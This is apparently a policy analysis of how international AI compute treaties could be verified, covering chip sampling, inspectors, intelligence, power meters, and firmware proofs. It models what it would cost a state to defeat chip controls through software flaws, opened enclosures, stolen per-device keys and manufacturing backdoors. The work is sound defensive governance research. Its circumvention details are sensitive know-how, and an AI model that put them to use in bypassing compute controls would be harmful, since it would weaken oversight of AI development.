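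The scheme also depends on the logging. Shavit acknowledges that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's built-in protections, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. If the owner has disabled logging on every chip in the run, and inspectors recognise only one altered chip in five, the number of samples needed each year rises from 60 to about 285, which is still practical. If the owner has disabled logging through a software flaw, no number of samples is enough, so Shavit's estimate of a small inspectorate assumes firmware that a state can't subvert. Shavit also notes that a chipmaker and a chip owner could together build a backdoor into the firmware. A proof that each side can check for itself would be a good answer to that.

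### Whistleblowers, intelligence and power meters

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of evidence for verifying a treaty, only one of which is built into the chips. The working paper drew on 18 expert interviews and had not been through formal peer review. The first layer uses the chips' own security features. Two more use external devices, which either tap the network between chips or measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think a full version of each layer could check compliance on its own. They expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until much more research has been done, while the human layers need relatively little preparation.

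Whistleblowers are useful because large secret projects need many people. If 300 people know about a violation, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 95%. The chances are unlikely to be independent, however, because a state can choose loyal staff and threaten all of them at once. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of both whistleblowing and interviews as unclear. Opening thousands of enclosures takes a large workforce, but a small team might find and use a software flaw, so whistleblowers are least likely to expose the attacks that physical inspectors miss.

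Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other state's permission. Aarne and Petrie expect them to watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour, companies that look like fronts, unexplained new buildings on satellite images, and old industrial sites that could hide a data centre. They could also try to penetrate the organisations that would plan an attack on the hardware. A good tip about where to look makes inspection far more efficient. If 1% of a country's chips are altered, and all of those are at a site with a tenth of its stock, then 10% of the chips at that site are altered. Perfect examinations of 30 chips there would have about the same chance of finding an altered one as perfect examinations of 300 chips from the whole stock.

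Intelligence is less likely to convince other governments than the one that collected it. An agency may be unwilling to reveal how it learned something, and Baker and colleagues note that third parties have trouble checking intelligence claims. One of Aarne and Petrie's examples is Operation Outside the Box, in which Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Intelligence had found the site, but no international inspector had visited it before the bombing.

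Power data are most useful for finding large undeclared clusters. The 30,000 uncovered H100s in the earlier smuggling example would draw about 21 megawatts at 700 watts each, before cooling. According to Ansari, analysts can roughly estimate FLOP from energy use, and infrared images can reveal a hidden data centre by its heat. But power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from climate or financial modelling, and Ansari found no published study of its false-alarm rate. Classifiers that combine power with other signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but in settings where nobody was trying to fool them.

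Meters can also provide some evidence of a software attack. If compromised firmware reports that chips are idle while they train a model, the electricity bill will be too high for idle chips, but a careful owner would instead report a permitted workload that uses the same amount of power. Baker and colleagues therefore propose combining sensors with checks that rerun part of the declared work, though they list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

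### Access and refusal

Shavit takes the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as a model for AI. The same kinds of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, much as the same chips can train harmless or forbidden models. Since 1970 the IAEA has checked that states keep to the permitted use. The treaty is a weaker precedent for inspecting the most powerful states, because its five recognised nuclear powers accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent. Russia let American inspectors check its missiles at random in return for assurance that the United States was observing the same limits. An AI treaty modelled on START would require the United States to open its data centres to Chinese inspectors, or at least to let them examine its chips.

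Shavit suggests taking the sampled chips to a neutral site after removing the storage, so inspectors do not have to enter the data centre. This also weakens a common excuse for refusing inspections. Aarne and Petrie propose adding cameras that watch for tampering without revealing what the chips compute, and logs of when each device was switched off, so the owner has to explain any gaps.

Allowing even a few exceptions can make random sampling much less likely to detect altered chips. Suppose inspectors draw 300 chips, the owner has altered 1% of its stock, and the owner may excuse six of the drawn chips as lost, broken or too sensitive to inspect. The sample contains three altered chips on average, so the owner can usually excuse them all. The chance of detection falls from 95% to about 3%, even if the examinations are perfect. Aarne and Petrie call a related difficulty the "missing chips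 problem", and suggest refusing operating licences to missing chips so that they stop working. That could restore confidence after a genuine loss, provided the firmware enforces the licence.

An agreement could also treat refusal as evidence. Shavit compares it to refusing a financial audit. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear non-proliferation already allows such a presumption, and that a treaty could make refusal a breach in its own right. This approach works well against a covert adversary.

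An overt adversary can expel the inspectors. After that, $n=0$ and examinations have no chance of finding anything. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The expulsion was a clear warning, but it gave other countries no way to stop the programme. They could have much less time to respond in the case of AI, since a state with a million unrestricted H100s could pass $10^{26}$ FLOP in about three days.

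After a state expels inspectors, only the chips' built-in controls can still directly restrict their use. Verified firmware would keep enforcing the rules, and the chips would stop working when their licences expired, but the owner could now tamper with the enclosures without expecting an inspection.

### How soon others must find out

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to examine whether a state would gain by breaking an agreement. Two rival states each value continued cooperation at 1. If one defects, the other abandons the agreement as soon as it finds out, and they race to develop AI. Let $V$ be the value of winning the race, $c$ the chance that racing ends in a catastrophe for both, and $w$ the chance that the first to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Cooperation is stable if

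$$V(1-c)\,w < 1.$$

$w$ stays near 50% if the rival detects the defection at once, and rises with delay as the defector builds a lead. The model doesn't convert a delay into a probability, so the last column below rests on an added assumption that $w$ rises steadily from 50% with immediate detection to 100% with a 12-month delay.

| Value of winning, $V$ | Chance of catastrophe, $c$ | $w$ must stay below | Longest tolerable delay |
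|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% | 5.8 months |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 10% | 56% | 1.3 months |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | 6 months |

Aarne and Petrie consider the first row reasonable and conclude that fast enough detection could keep an agreement stable. Their choice of $c$ draws partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They have no comparable evidence for $V$, and the result depends heavily on it. They say $V$ would lie between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount gained, and they choose 1.5 as a compromise between that and near-indifference to further gains. A state that values winning at 2 would need to expect detection within weeks for the agreement to hold.

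If the danger is great enough, cooperation is stable no matter how slow detection is. Aarne and Petrie give the condition as $c > 1/V$, but their own inequality implies $c > 1 - 1/V$, a threshold of 33% for $V=1.5$ and 50% for $V=2$. They acknowledge that no real state would be indifferent to its odds in this way, and that most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. That preference makes defection more tempting than the table suggests.

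The model also gives a rough estimate of how much inspection is enough. Suppose a defector has a 50% chance of winning if inspectors catch it early and 90% if they don't. With $V=1.5$ and $c=10\%$, a 40% chance of early detection is enough to deter it. If the altered share is 1%, reaching that chance takes about 50 perfect examinations. With $V=2$, deterrence requires an 86% chance, which takes about 200 examinations. Deterrence can therefore work with less inspection than near-certain detection requires, if the state weighs its own interests roughly as the model assumes.

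Aarne and Petrie expect agreements based only on treaty verification to be more stable than agreements in which the chips enforce the rules. Under treaty verification alone, a rival that detects cheating can abandon the limits immediately. If the chips enforce the rules, the rival's own chips remain locked while the defector uses its bypass, which raises $w$. The defector's lead grows slowly if the bypass requires physical work on each chip, but a software flaw could release many chips at once. Aarne and Petrie say this is hard to rule out and might keep states from joining. A firmware proof would reduce this risk, so it could matter more for getting such an agreement signed than for any later inspection.

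### The US-China talks of 2026

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a passage on the agreement from each government, and neither passage mentions inspection. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

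Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspecting AI chips would be a poor way to monitor it, because a chip's records don't show who approved a military operation. Petrie and colleagues consider guarantee hardware more speculative in weapons than in data centres, partly because it is very hard to ensure that nobody swaps out the chip during a conflict.

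The incident channel could still create some of the institutions inspections would need. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. But each government would choose which reports to pass on, and the other would have no right to check them. VOA also quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations between the two countries allow.

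## Whether physical attacks set the limit on security

When inspectors can't get in, only the defences built into a state's chips protect them, and the state can attack whichever defence is weakest. This suggests an argument against spending much on formal verification. A proof removes the cheap attacks, which go through software, but a powerful state can afford expensive physical ones. It will therefore break into the enclosure, so the strength of the enclosure determines how secure the chip is, however good the proof is.

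Davidad holds the first premise. He thinks "the defender just wins" in software once both sides are as capable as they can be, and that securing hardware against physical attack is "less clearly possible". Petrie and Aarne hold the second, since they think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. Aarne, Fist and Withers add in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the American think tank CNAS, that companies don't typically design commercial chip security to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) makes the same point about the confidential computing that blockchain applications use.

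Someone can accept the premises and still reject the conclusion. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara and colleagues want designers to prioritise physical security, but they also think formal verification could give strong evidence that the software is secure. Davidad believes a strong enough enclosure is possible. Every volume has a surface around it and signals weaken with distance, so he thinks designers should be able to list every way information could escape and mask each one with noise. This is an intuition about physics, and nobody could prove such a list complete.

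An attacker has only two routes, through the software or through the physical enclosure. Once a proof has closed the software route, the enclosure sets the limit on security almost by definition. The value of the proof depends on how much lower that limit would be without it.

### The cheaper of two routes

Let $N$ be the number of chips a state needs to free from the rules. An attack has a fixed cost $F$, which the state pays once to develop it, and a per-chip cost $c$, so the total is

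$$K(N) = F + cN.$$

If $K_s$ is the cost of the software route and $K_p$ the cost of the physical one, the state pays the smaller of the two. A proof that closes the software route leaves only $K_p$, so it raises the cost of the cheapest attack by

$$\max(0,\; K_p - K_s).$$

The figures below are assumptions chosen to show how the comparison works. Finding a software flaw costs $20 million, and exploiting it adds no cost per chip. Learning to defeat a weak enclosure costs $1 million, and each chip then costs $500 to attack. For a strong enclosure, those costs are $200 million and $5,000 per chip. The example leaves out a third route, backdoors added during manufacture.

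| Chips needed | Software flaw | Weak enclosure | Strong enclosure | Added by the proof, weak enclosure | Added by the proof, strong enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $1 million | $200 million | Nothing | $180 million |
| 10,000 | $20 million | $6 million | $250 million | Nothing | $230 million |
| 38,000 | $20 million | $20 million | $390 million | Nothing | $370 million |
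| 100,000 | $20 million | $51 million | $700 million | $31 million | $680 million |
| 1,000,000 | $20 million | $501 million | $5.2 billion | $481 million | $5.18 billion |

Physical attacks do set the limit on security for a single chip behind a weak enclosure. A thief who wants one model's weights would open the casing for about $1 million rather than attack the software, so the proof adds nothing. Above 38,000 chips, attacking the software costs less than opening the casings. At 100,000 chips, the proof raises the cost of the cheapest attack from $20 million to $51 million with the weak enclosure, or to $700 million with the strong one.

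A similar argument could be made against the enclosure. Without a proof, replacing the weak enclosure with the strong one on 100,000 chips does not raise the state's cost, because it can still exploit the software flaw for $20 million. With a proof, the same replacement raises the state's cost by $649 million. So the more a government spends on its enclosures, the stronger its reason to pay for a proof as well.

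The number of chips the state needs depends on its goal and how long it can wait. At the training speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would exceed a treaty limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about a month, while 10,000 would take nearly ten months. A patient state could therefore exceed the limit within a year by opening 10,000 weak enclosures at a total cost of $6 million, and formal verification would not raise that cost.

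Physical attacks are slower than software attacks, as well as more expensive. If opening one chip's enclosure takes ten hours of skilled labour, opening 100,000 takes a million hours, or a year's work for about 500 people. A small team could exploit a software flaw on the same number of chips within days.

On the other hand, software flaws may not last. In the design that CNAS proposes, owners must install a corrected version when someone finds a flaw. If outsiders found and fixed each flaw within three months, a state that wanted a year of unrestricted use would need four flaws, which would cost $80 million. Opening 100,000 weak enclosures for $51 million would be cheaper, and the proof would again add nothing. But outsiders can't fix a flaw they don't know about, and a state that can bypass the update check can ignore the fix. A proof about the update check is therefore especially useful,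 because every later repair depends on that check.

### Whether physical attacks scale

Ansari concludes that physical attacks by states "do not scale". In the formula, that would mean the per-chip cost is very high. Petrie and Aarne are less sure. They think that if a state in open breach found a weakness in the hardware, it could set up a systematic process for disabling the guarantees on many accelerators.

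Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. The main adversary he considers is a secret project with about $1 billion and no state backing, and he treats a state as the harder case. With the strong enclosure assumed above, $1 billion would open 160,000 chips. To keep the project below 10,000, each chip would have to cost more than $80,000 to open. That is twice the $40,000 per chip assumed in the smuggling example, so the project would save money by buying chips without guarantee hardware, if it could find a seller.

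A tamper-responsive enclosure can push the cost that high by destroying chips. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a failed attempt ruins a chip worth $v$, the average cost of each working chip is

$$c' = \frac{c + (1-p)\,v}{p}.$$

The next table uses the strong enclosure's $5,000 per attempt and a chip worth $40,000.

| Attempts that succeed | Cost per working chip | Total for 100,000 chips |
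|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5,000 | $700 million |
| 90% | $10,000 | $1.2 billion |
| 50% | $50,000 | $5.2 billion |
| 10% | $410,000 | $41.2 billion |

Ansari's claim looks much more plausible if the enclosure destroys at least half of the chips that the state tries to open. If half of its attempts succeeded, the state would ruin 100,000 chips to free 100,000.

Practice helps the state. If the cost of an attempt falls by 10% each time the number of attempts doubles, the 100,000th attempt costs about $870, compared with $5,000 for the first. An experienced team would also ruin fewer chips. Ansari's reasoning applies better to a laboratory that edits circuits one at a time than to a workshop that has already opened thousands of identical devices. Whether physical attacks scale therefore depends on how often the tamper response works against experienced attackers, and Ansari gives no figures for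 that.

### Raising the cost inside the chip

Petrie proposes another way to increase the per-chip cost, which is to spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the accelerator. Whenever the chip powers on, each block starts with a usage allowance of zero and generates a random number. An outside authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and increases its allowance. The allowance falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block disables an essential part of the chip, such as a switch that directs data.

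An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. For a chip with 10,000 blocks, that means at least 5,000 successful changes. If each change has an independent 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact, the chip survives all of them with probability

$$0.999^{5000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

If each change has a 99.99% chance of success, the probability that all of them succeed is 61%. The design is therefore much more likely to destroy a chip when the attacker is careless than when the attacker is very careful, though even a very careful attacker would have to make thousands of changes to every chip.

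Space on the chip is probably a smaller problem than the work of designing and testing protection against leaked signals and deliberate disturbances. Ansari doubts that Petrie's budget of about 40,000 transistors per block leaves enough room for this protection, but 10,000 blocks of twice that size would use only about 1% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

Thousands of identical blocks don't protect against a mistake in their logic, because every copy contains it. A state that found the mistake could use software to disable every block on every chip it owned. Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography, so that a single flaw would not defeat them all. A proof would also help, and a block this small should be far easier to prove correct than a full guarantee processor. The physical protection again makes the proof more valuable, because forcing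 an attacker to make thousands of changes per chip achieves little if the logic offers an easier way in.

### When one chip's secret works on many

The main objection to Ansari's claim is that a state may not need to open every chip. If all the chips share a secret, opening one could be enough to defeat the rest. With the strong enclosure in the example, freeing 100,000 chips would then cost about $200 million instead of $700 million, because the state would pay the fixed cost and then $5,000 only once. With the weak enclosure, it would cost about $1 million instead of $51 million. That is less than the price of a software flaw, so the proof would add no security, however many chips the state wanted to free.

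Designers can prevent this by giving each device its own signing key. A treaty partner would keep a list of the matching public keys, and a stolen key could produce certificates in the name of only one device. Those certificates couldn't credibly account for the work of a whole cluster. A chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second can do about $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ in a day, so the partner would detect a key that certified more than that. To disguise the work of 100,000 chips, the state would have to steal 100,000 keys, which brings the cost back to $700 million.

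Sharing keys within small groups of chips is a poor compromise. With one key for every ten chips, the state would have to open 10,000 devices, at a total cost of $250 million. With one key for every 1,000 chips, it would have to open only 100, at a total cost of just over $200 million.

Revocation limits how long a stolen key is useful. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure for connecting devices into a cluster that could support revocation. Each guarantee processor requests permission from an outside governance system to send data to certain other devices, and the system returns an approval and their public keys. If the theft of a device's key were detected, the system could stop approving that device. In another version, each processor looks up the keys in its own table instead of requesting them. This gives the governance system less power over the cluster, but a stolen key would keep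 working until every table had been updated.

If other countries detected and revoked half of the stolen keys each year, the state would have to extract another 50,000, at a cost of $250 million a year. In practice, the first few discoveries might end the treaty. But nobody will revoke a key unless they suspect it was stolen, and if an intruder copies a key without setting off the tamper response, the device will go on sending its "all OK" signal.

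A compromised device can also endanger communication between other devices. To save computation, Petrie and Aarne's procedure has each sender use one temporary key for all the devices that receive its data. An intruder who controls one recipient could read the sender's messages to the others or forge new ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally use its private key to sign a summary of what it has sent, which would expose forgeries but wouldn't keep the messages secret.

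Per-device keys don't protect information that is the same for every chip, such as the accelerator's firmware. Encrypting the firmware differently for each device wouldn't help once the state had a readable copy. Settings tuned for each chip would be harder to reuse, but Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker could get around this with a working copy of the tuning procedure.

Petrie's off-switches avoid the problem differently. A block that only checks licences needs the authority's public key, which isn't secret, so opening the chip reveals nothing that would unlock another. This works for enforcement but not for certificates about past use, which a device can't sign without a private key. The authority's private key, which signs the licences, also becomes a very valuable target, since anyone who stole it could license every chip that accepts it. Petrie would require several parties to cooperate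 to use that key, and would assign different keys to different batches of chips.

### How AI could change the costs

Most of the assumed $20 million price of a software flaw would pay skilled people to search through code, and AI systems could do much of that work. A state with its own AI laboratories could run many such searches at once. If the price of a flaw fell to $2 million and the weak enclosure stayed the same, a software attack would be cheaper than a physical one above 2,000 chips instead of 38,000.

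AI could also make physical attacks cheaper to develop, for example by helping engineers analyse a circuit or interpret measurements. At first, it would help less with the work technicians have to do on each device. The table below shows what would happen under the further assumption that AI cuts every fixed cost by 90% and leaves per-chip costs unchanged.

| Attack on 100,000 chips | Original cost | Fixed cost 90% lower |
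|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | $20 million | $2 million |
| Weak enclosure | $51 million | $50.1 million |
| Strong enclosure | $700 million | $520 million |
| Strong enclosure, shared secret | $200 million | $20 million |

Defences that force an attacker to work on every chip keep most of their value, while those that rely on a single difficult discovery lose nearly all of it. The proof matters more in relative terms. With the strong enclosure, it now makes the cheapest attack 260 times as expensive, up from 35 times. Unique keys also matter more, because a shared secret would let the state defeat the strong enclosure for the original price of a software flaw.

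If robots also cut the per-chip costs by 90%, every figure would fall to a tenth. The proof would still matter as much relative to the enclosure, but the best protected chips would cost only $70 million to free. Whether AI favours attackers of hardware therefore depends a lot on how well it can automate delicate manual work.

Defenders can use the same AI systems to find and fix flaws before the chips ship. This helps, especially with a small program whose code is public, but as with a red team, failing to find a flaw doesn't show that none exists. Without a proof, a government might never learn that a rival's AI systems had become better than its own at finding flaws.

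AI could also make the proof easier to produce. Davidad thinks the remaining obstacle to proving larger systems correct is mostly labour rather than unsolved mathematics, and gives the example of adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and proving them correct. If he is right, AI systems that make software flaws easier to find would also make them easier to rule out. AI would help less with the enclosure, because even if it designed a better one, someone would still have to build it and test it against people trying to get in.

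### From no bypass to an unprofitable bypass

The designers of flexHEG have lowered the level of protection they ask for. The August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, required that there be no technically viable bypass that left the device usable. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne asked only that circumvention not be worthwhile "for most actors in most circumstances".

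In the 2024 demand, Davidad accepts that people can always crush a machine or slice it open, but wants the device to be useless afterwards. In the formula for failed attempts, the probability of success therefore has to be zero, so that no budget is large enough for an attack to succeed. A single software flaw would fail this test, so meeting it requires something as strong as a proof. The enclosure also has to be perfect, and states' ability to defeat current devices makes that a serious problem.

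The memo sets such a strict requirement because penalties may come too late. If a violation leads to a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to punish, or no point in punishing them. Each country would therefore need to be confident that no rival was technically able to break the rules. The 2025 standard drops this requirement and relies on governments to weigh the drawbacks of a violation against its benefits.

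The two standards overlapped for a time. Petrie and colleagues, also writing in April 2025, still wanted enclosures that could resist highly motivated states, but accepted that early versions might have to compromise on security. Ansari reports that they also thought the original plan for fully automatic checks on the device was unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see such checks as violating their sovereignty. Engineering was therefore only one reason for lowering the standard.

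The new standard is easier to meet, but a powerful state is the actor most likely to be an exception. A state that bought 100,000 chips at $40,000 each has spent $4 billion. If unrestricted use of the chips is worth that much to it, an attack cost of $700 million won't deter it. With a fixed cost of $200 million, the attack would be worthwhile unless opening each chip cost more than $38,000.

Petrie and Aarne don't expect the hardware to provide all of the deterrence. They also count on inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers. If $B$ is the benefit of cheating, $P$ the chance of detection and $L$ the loss that detection would bring, cheating is unprofitable when

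$$F + cN + PL > B.$$

In the example, the hardware accounts for $700 million of the $4 billion, so the expected loss from detection must exceed $3.3 billion. With a 95% chance of detection, the loss itself must exceed about $3.5 billion. A loss that large might deter a covert adversary, but an overt adversary has already accepted it, so only the cost of the attack can still deter them.

Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent and credit it with making secret violations harder through impromptu inspections. It is an awkward example because the convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme after ratifying it. A treaty can make cheating harder and still fail to stop a state that strongly wants to cheat.

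Applying the 2025 standard also requires knowing what an attack costs, and the figures in this example are invented. CNAS proposes a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of current AI chips, which could replace some of the guesses with evidence. If someone won a $1 million prize within a month, the fixed cost would clearly be low. An unclaimed prize would be much weaker evidence that the cost is high, since a state with a working attack would keep it secret.

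## How large a share of the assurance comes from the proof

Prizes and red teams could replace invented attack costs with measured ones. But even with exact costs, we could not assign the proof a single percentage of the assurance, because the layers' contributions can't simply be added together. An attacker needs only one way in and takes the cheapest, so strengthening one layer may achieve nothing until the others are strong too.

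### Three layers and the cheapest way in

A state that wants to free 100,000 chips from the rules can exploit a software flaw, open the enclosures, or have a backdoor added during manufacture. The table below adds the backdoor to the earlier cost comparison. All the figures are illustrative assumptions, not published estimates.

| Attack route | Protection | Cost without it | Cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|
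| Software flaw | Proof | $20 million | $1,000 million |
| Physical attack | Strong enclosure instead of a weak one | $51 million | $700 million |
| Manufacturing backdoor | Control of manufacture and distribution ("supply control") | $50 million | $500 million |

After the proof, a state could still pay to break the software, because the specification may contain a mistake or one of the proof's assumptions may be false. Raising the cost of that attack from $1 billion to $10 billion would not make the chip's controls more expensive to defeat here, since other methods of attack would still be cheaper.

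With no added protection, the cheapest attack costs the state $20 million. The next table gives the cheapest attack under every combination of protections and how much each combination adds to that cost.

| Protections in place | Cheapest attack | Cost | Gain over $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Software flaw | $20 million | 0 |
| Proof | Backdoor | $50 million | $30 million |
| Enclosure | Software flaw | $20 million | 0 |
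| Supply control | Software flaw | $20 million | 0 |
| Enclosure and supply control | Software flaw | $20 million | 0 |
| Proof and enclosure | Backdoor | $50 million | $30 million |
| Proof and supply control | Physical attack | $51 million | $31 million |
| All three | Backdoor | $500 million | $480 million |

The enclosure and supply control provide no assurance without the proof, even together, because a software flaw bypasses both. Ansari points out that putting all the checks in one guarantee processor makes them easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure.

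Separately, the three protections gain a total of $30 million. Together they gain $480 million, and the additional $450 million can't be attributed to any one of them. A government would credit the proof with $30 million if it added the proof first and with the full $480 million if it added the proof last, even though the hardware would be identical.

This could mislead a government that builds the system in stages and measures progress after each one. If it starts with the proof and then adds supply control, the second stage seems to add only $1 million. The government might reasonably stop there and miss the $449 million that a strong enclosure would add.

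### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value is a standard way to divide a joint gain. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. It adds the contributors one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages the results over every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the gain from a set of layers $S$, and $S_\pi$ is the set already in place when layer $i$ arrives in order $\pi$, the value of layer $i$ among $n$ layers is

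$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(S_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(S_\pi)\right].$$

Three layers can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Added by the proof | Added by the enclosure | Added by supply control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, enclosure, supply control | $30 million | 0 | $450 million |
| Proof, supply control, enclosure | $30 million | $449 million | $1 million |
| Enclosure, proof, supply control | $30 million | 0 | $450 million |
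| Enclosure, supply control, proof | $480 million | 0 | 0 |
| Supply control, proof, enclosure | $31 million | $449 million | 0 |
| Supply control, enclosure, proof | $480 million | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **$180 million** | **$150 million** | **$150 million** |

By this measure, the proof accounts for about 38% of the gain and the other two layers for about 31% each. The method has some appeal because the shares always add up to the total, and a layer that never helps gets a share of zero. But it gives equal weight to every order in which the layers could be added, and a real government has only one starting point. For a government that already has a strong enclosure and a well-controlled supply chain, the relevant figure for the proof is $480 million.

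The calculation also treats the routes as separate. A flaw in the software that handles alarms might let a state switch off the tamper response and then open the enclosures cheaply. In that case, the strong enclosure's $700 million would depend partly on the proof.

### Comparison with a well-tested processor

So far we have assumed that, without the proof, exploiting a flaw in the processor costs only $20 million. Suppose instead that developers follow ordinary good practice without a proof, and exploiting a flaw costs $200 million. The cheapest attack is then a $50 million backdoor with or without the proof, so the proof by itself does not raise the cost of a successful attack.

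With the other two protections in place, the software flaw is again the cheapest route at $200 million, and a proof raises the cost to $500 million. The proof therefore adds $300 million if it comes last and nothing if it comes earlier. Averaged over all the orders in which the protections could be added, its contribution falls to $100 million, or 22% of the total gain of $450 million. The enclosure and supply control each contribute about $175 million.

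Good testing thus provides much of the assurance that the proof would otherwise add in this example. But a red team's failure to find a flaw doesn't establish that finding one would cost $200 million. If AI systems later cut that cost by 90%, it would return to $20 million, and the proof's average contribution would rise back to $180 million. Chips already in data centres would lose the added protection from testing, even though the chips themselves hadn't changed.

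### How the attacker's aims change the share

The proof's share of the assurance also depends on the number of chips. The table below again uses the processor with $20 million flaws and the earlier fixed and per-chip costs for physical attacks. It assumes that software flaws and backdoors cost the same for any number of chips.

| Chips the state needs | Total gain | Proof's share | Enclosure's share | Supply control's share |
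|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $199 million | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| 10,000 | $244 million | 33% | 39% | 27% |
| 100,000 | $480 million | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | $480 million | 53% | 0% | 47% |

The enclosure's share of the assurance falls to zero at a million chips because opening even weak enclosures would then cost $501 million, slightly more than a backdoor under strict supply control. A stronger enclosure would add delay but would not raise the cost of the cheapest attack.

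Governments may care less about how much an attack costs than about whether it happens. By that measure, the proof's share of deterrence for the same device depends on how much the attacking state is willing to spend. A state willing to spend $40 million would attack without the proof but not with it, regardless of the other layers, so the proof accounts for all of the deterrence. Stopping a state willing to spend $300 million takes all three layers, so each accounts for a third. A state willing to spend $600 million attacks anyway, so the proof's share is zero.

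A powerful state may well fall into the last group, given the value of 100,000 chips. How much the proof adds then depends on the other obstacles the state faces, including inspectors, the time an attack takes and the seller's power to withhold licences.

### A covert treaty breaker under inspection

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* calls covert adversaries a "sweet spot" for technical measures, because either a lower chance of successful tampering or a higher chance of detection can deter them. Inspection makes an attacker more likely to be caught, but how much more likely depends on the method of attack.

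Suppose the chips have a weak enclosure, nobody has tightened supply control, and detection would cost the state $4 billion in lost cooperation and retaliation. Suppose also that inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a large number of opened enclosures and a 50% chance of detecting a manufacturing backdoor, but cannot detect a software attack by physical examination.

| Attack route | Price of the attack | Expected loss from detection | Total |
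|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, no proof | $20 million | 0 | $20 million |
| Software route, with a proof | $1,000 million | 0 | $1,000 million |
| Physical attack | $51 million | $3,800 million | $3,851 million |
| Manufacturing backdoor | $50 million | $2,000 million | $2,050 million |

With inspectors, the proof alone adds $980 million to the cost of cheating, compared with $30 million without them, because inspection has already made the other routes expensive and left the software as the obvious way to cheat. A proof is worth more in this situation than in the other three considered here.

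The result depends on inspectors recognising when an enclosure has been opened. If the state can open one without any examination detecting it, a physical attack costs only $51 million and the proof's contribution falls to $31 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips, including seals and video surveillance, as highly feasible within one to five years. That rating covers whether such chips can be deployed, not how well they would resist a state, and Johnston's record with seals is a reason for caution.

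The proof should come first because the guarantee processor's software limits security here. Once the proof is finished, an attacker's remaining ways in through the software are mainly mistakes in the specification and false assumptions, so outside review of the specification becomes the best use of further effort. Blind tests of inspectors should come next. They would be fairly cheap, and without them nobody knows whether the proof has gained $980 million or $31 million.

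### An overt treaty breaker

Once a state breaks a treaty openly, the risk of detection no longer restrains it, so security is only as strong as the tamper-responsive enclosure. Longview Philanthropy thinks overt adversaries such as rival states probably can't be prevented from tampering successfully.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is more hopeful in its *Application Announcement* (2024), which invited proposals for flexHEG research. It accepts that a state may succeed against individual devices, but considers it feasible to make attacks on tens of thousands of chips unattractive, for example by requiring expensive work on each chip with a high failure rate. Both funders could be right, because a state might be able to defeat the enclosure but ruin too many of its chips in the process.

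The proof can still buy time by removing the attack that frees every chip at once. Suppose the state frees $\rho$ chips a day by opening enclosures and puts each one to work immediately. At the training speed assumed earlier, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. While the state still has chips left to open, it reaches the limit after $t$ days when

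$$\frac{\rho t^2}{2} = 2.9\ \text{million}.$$

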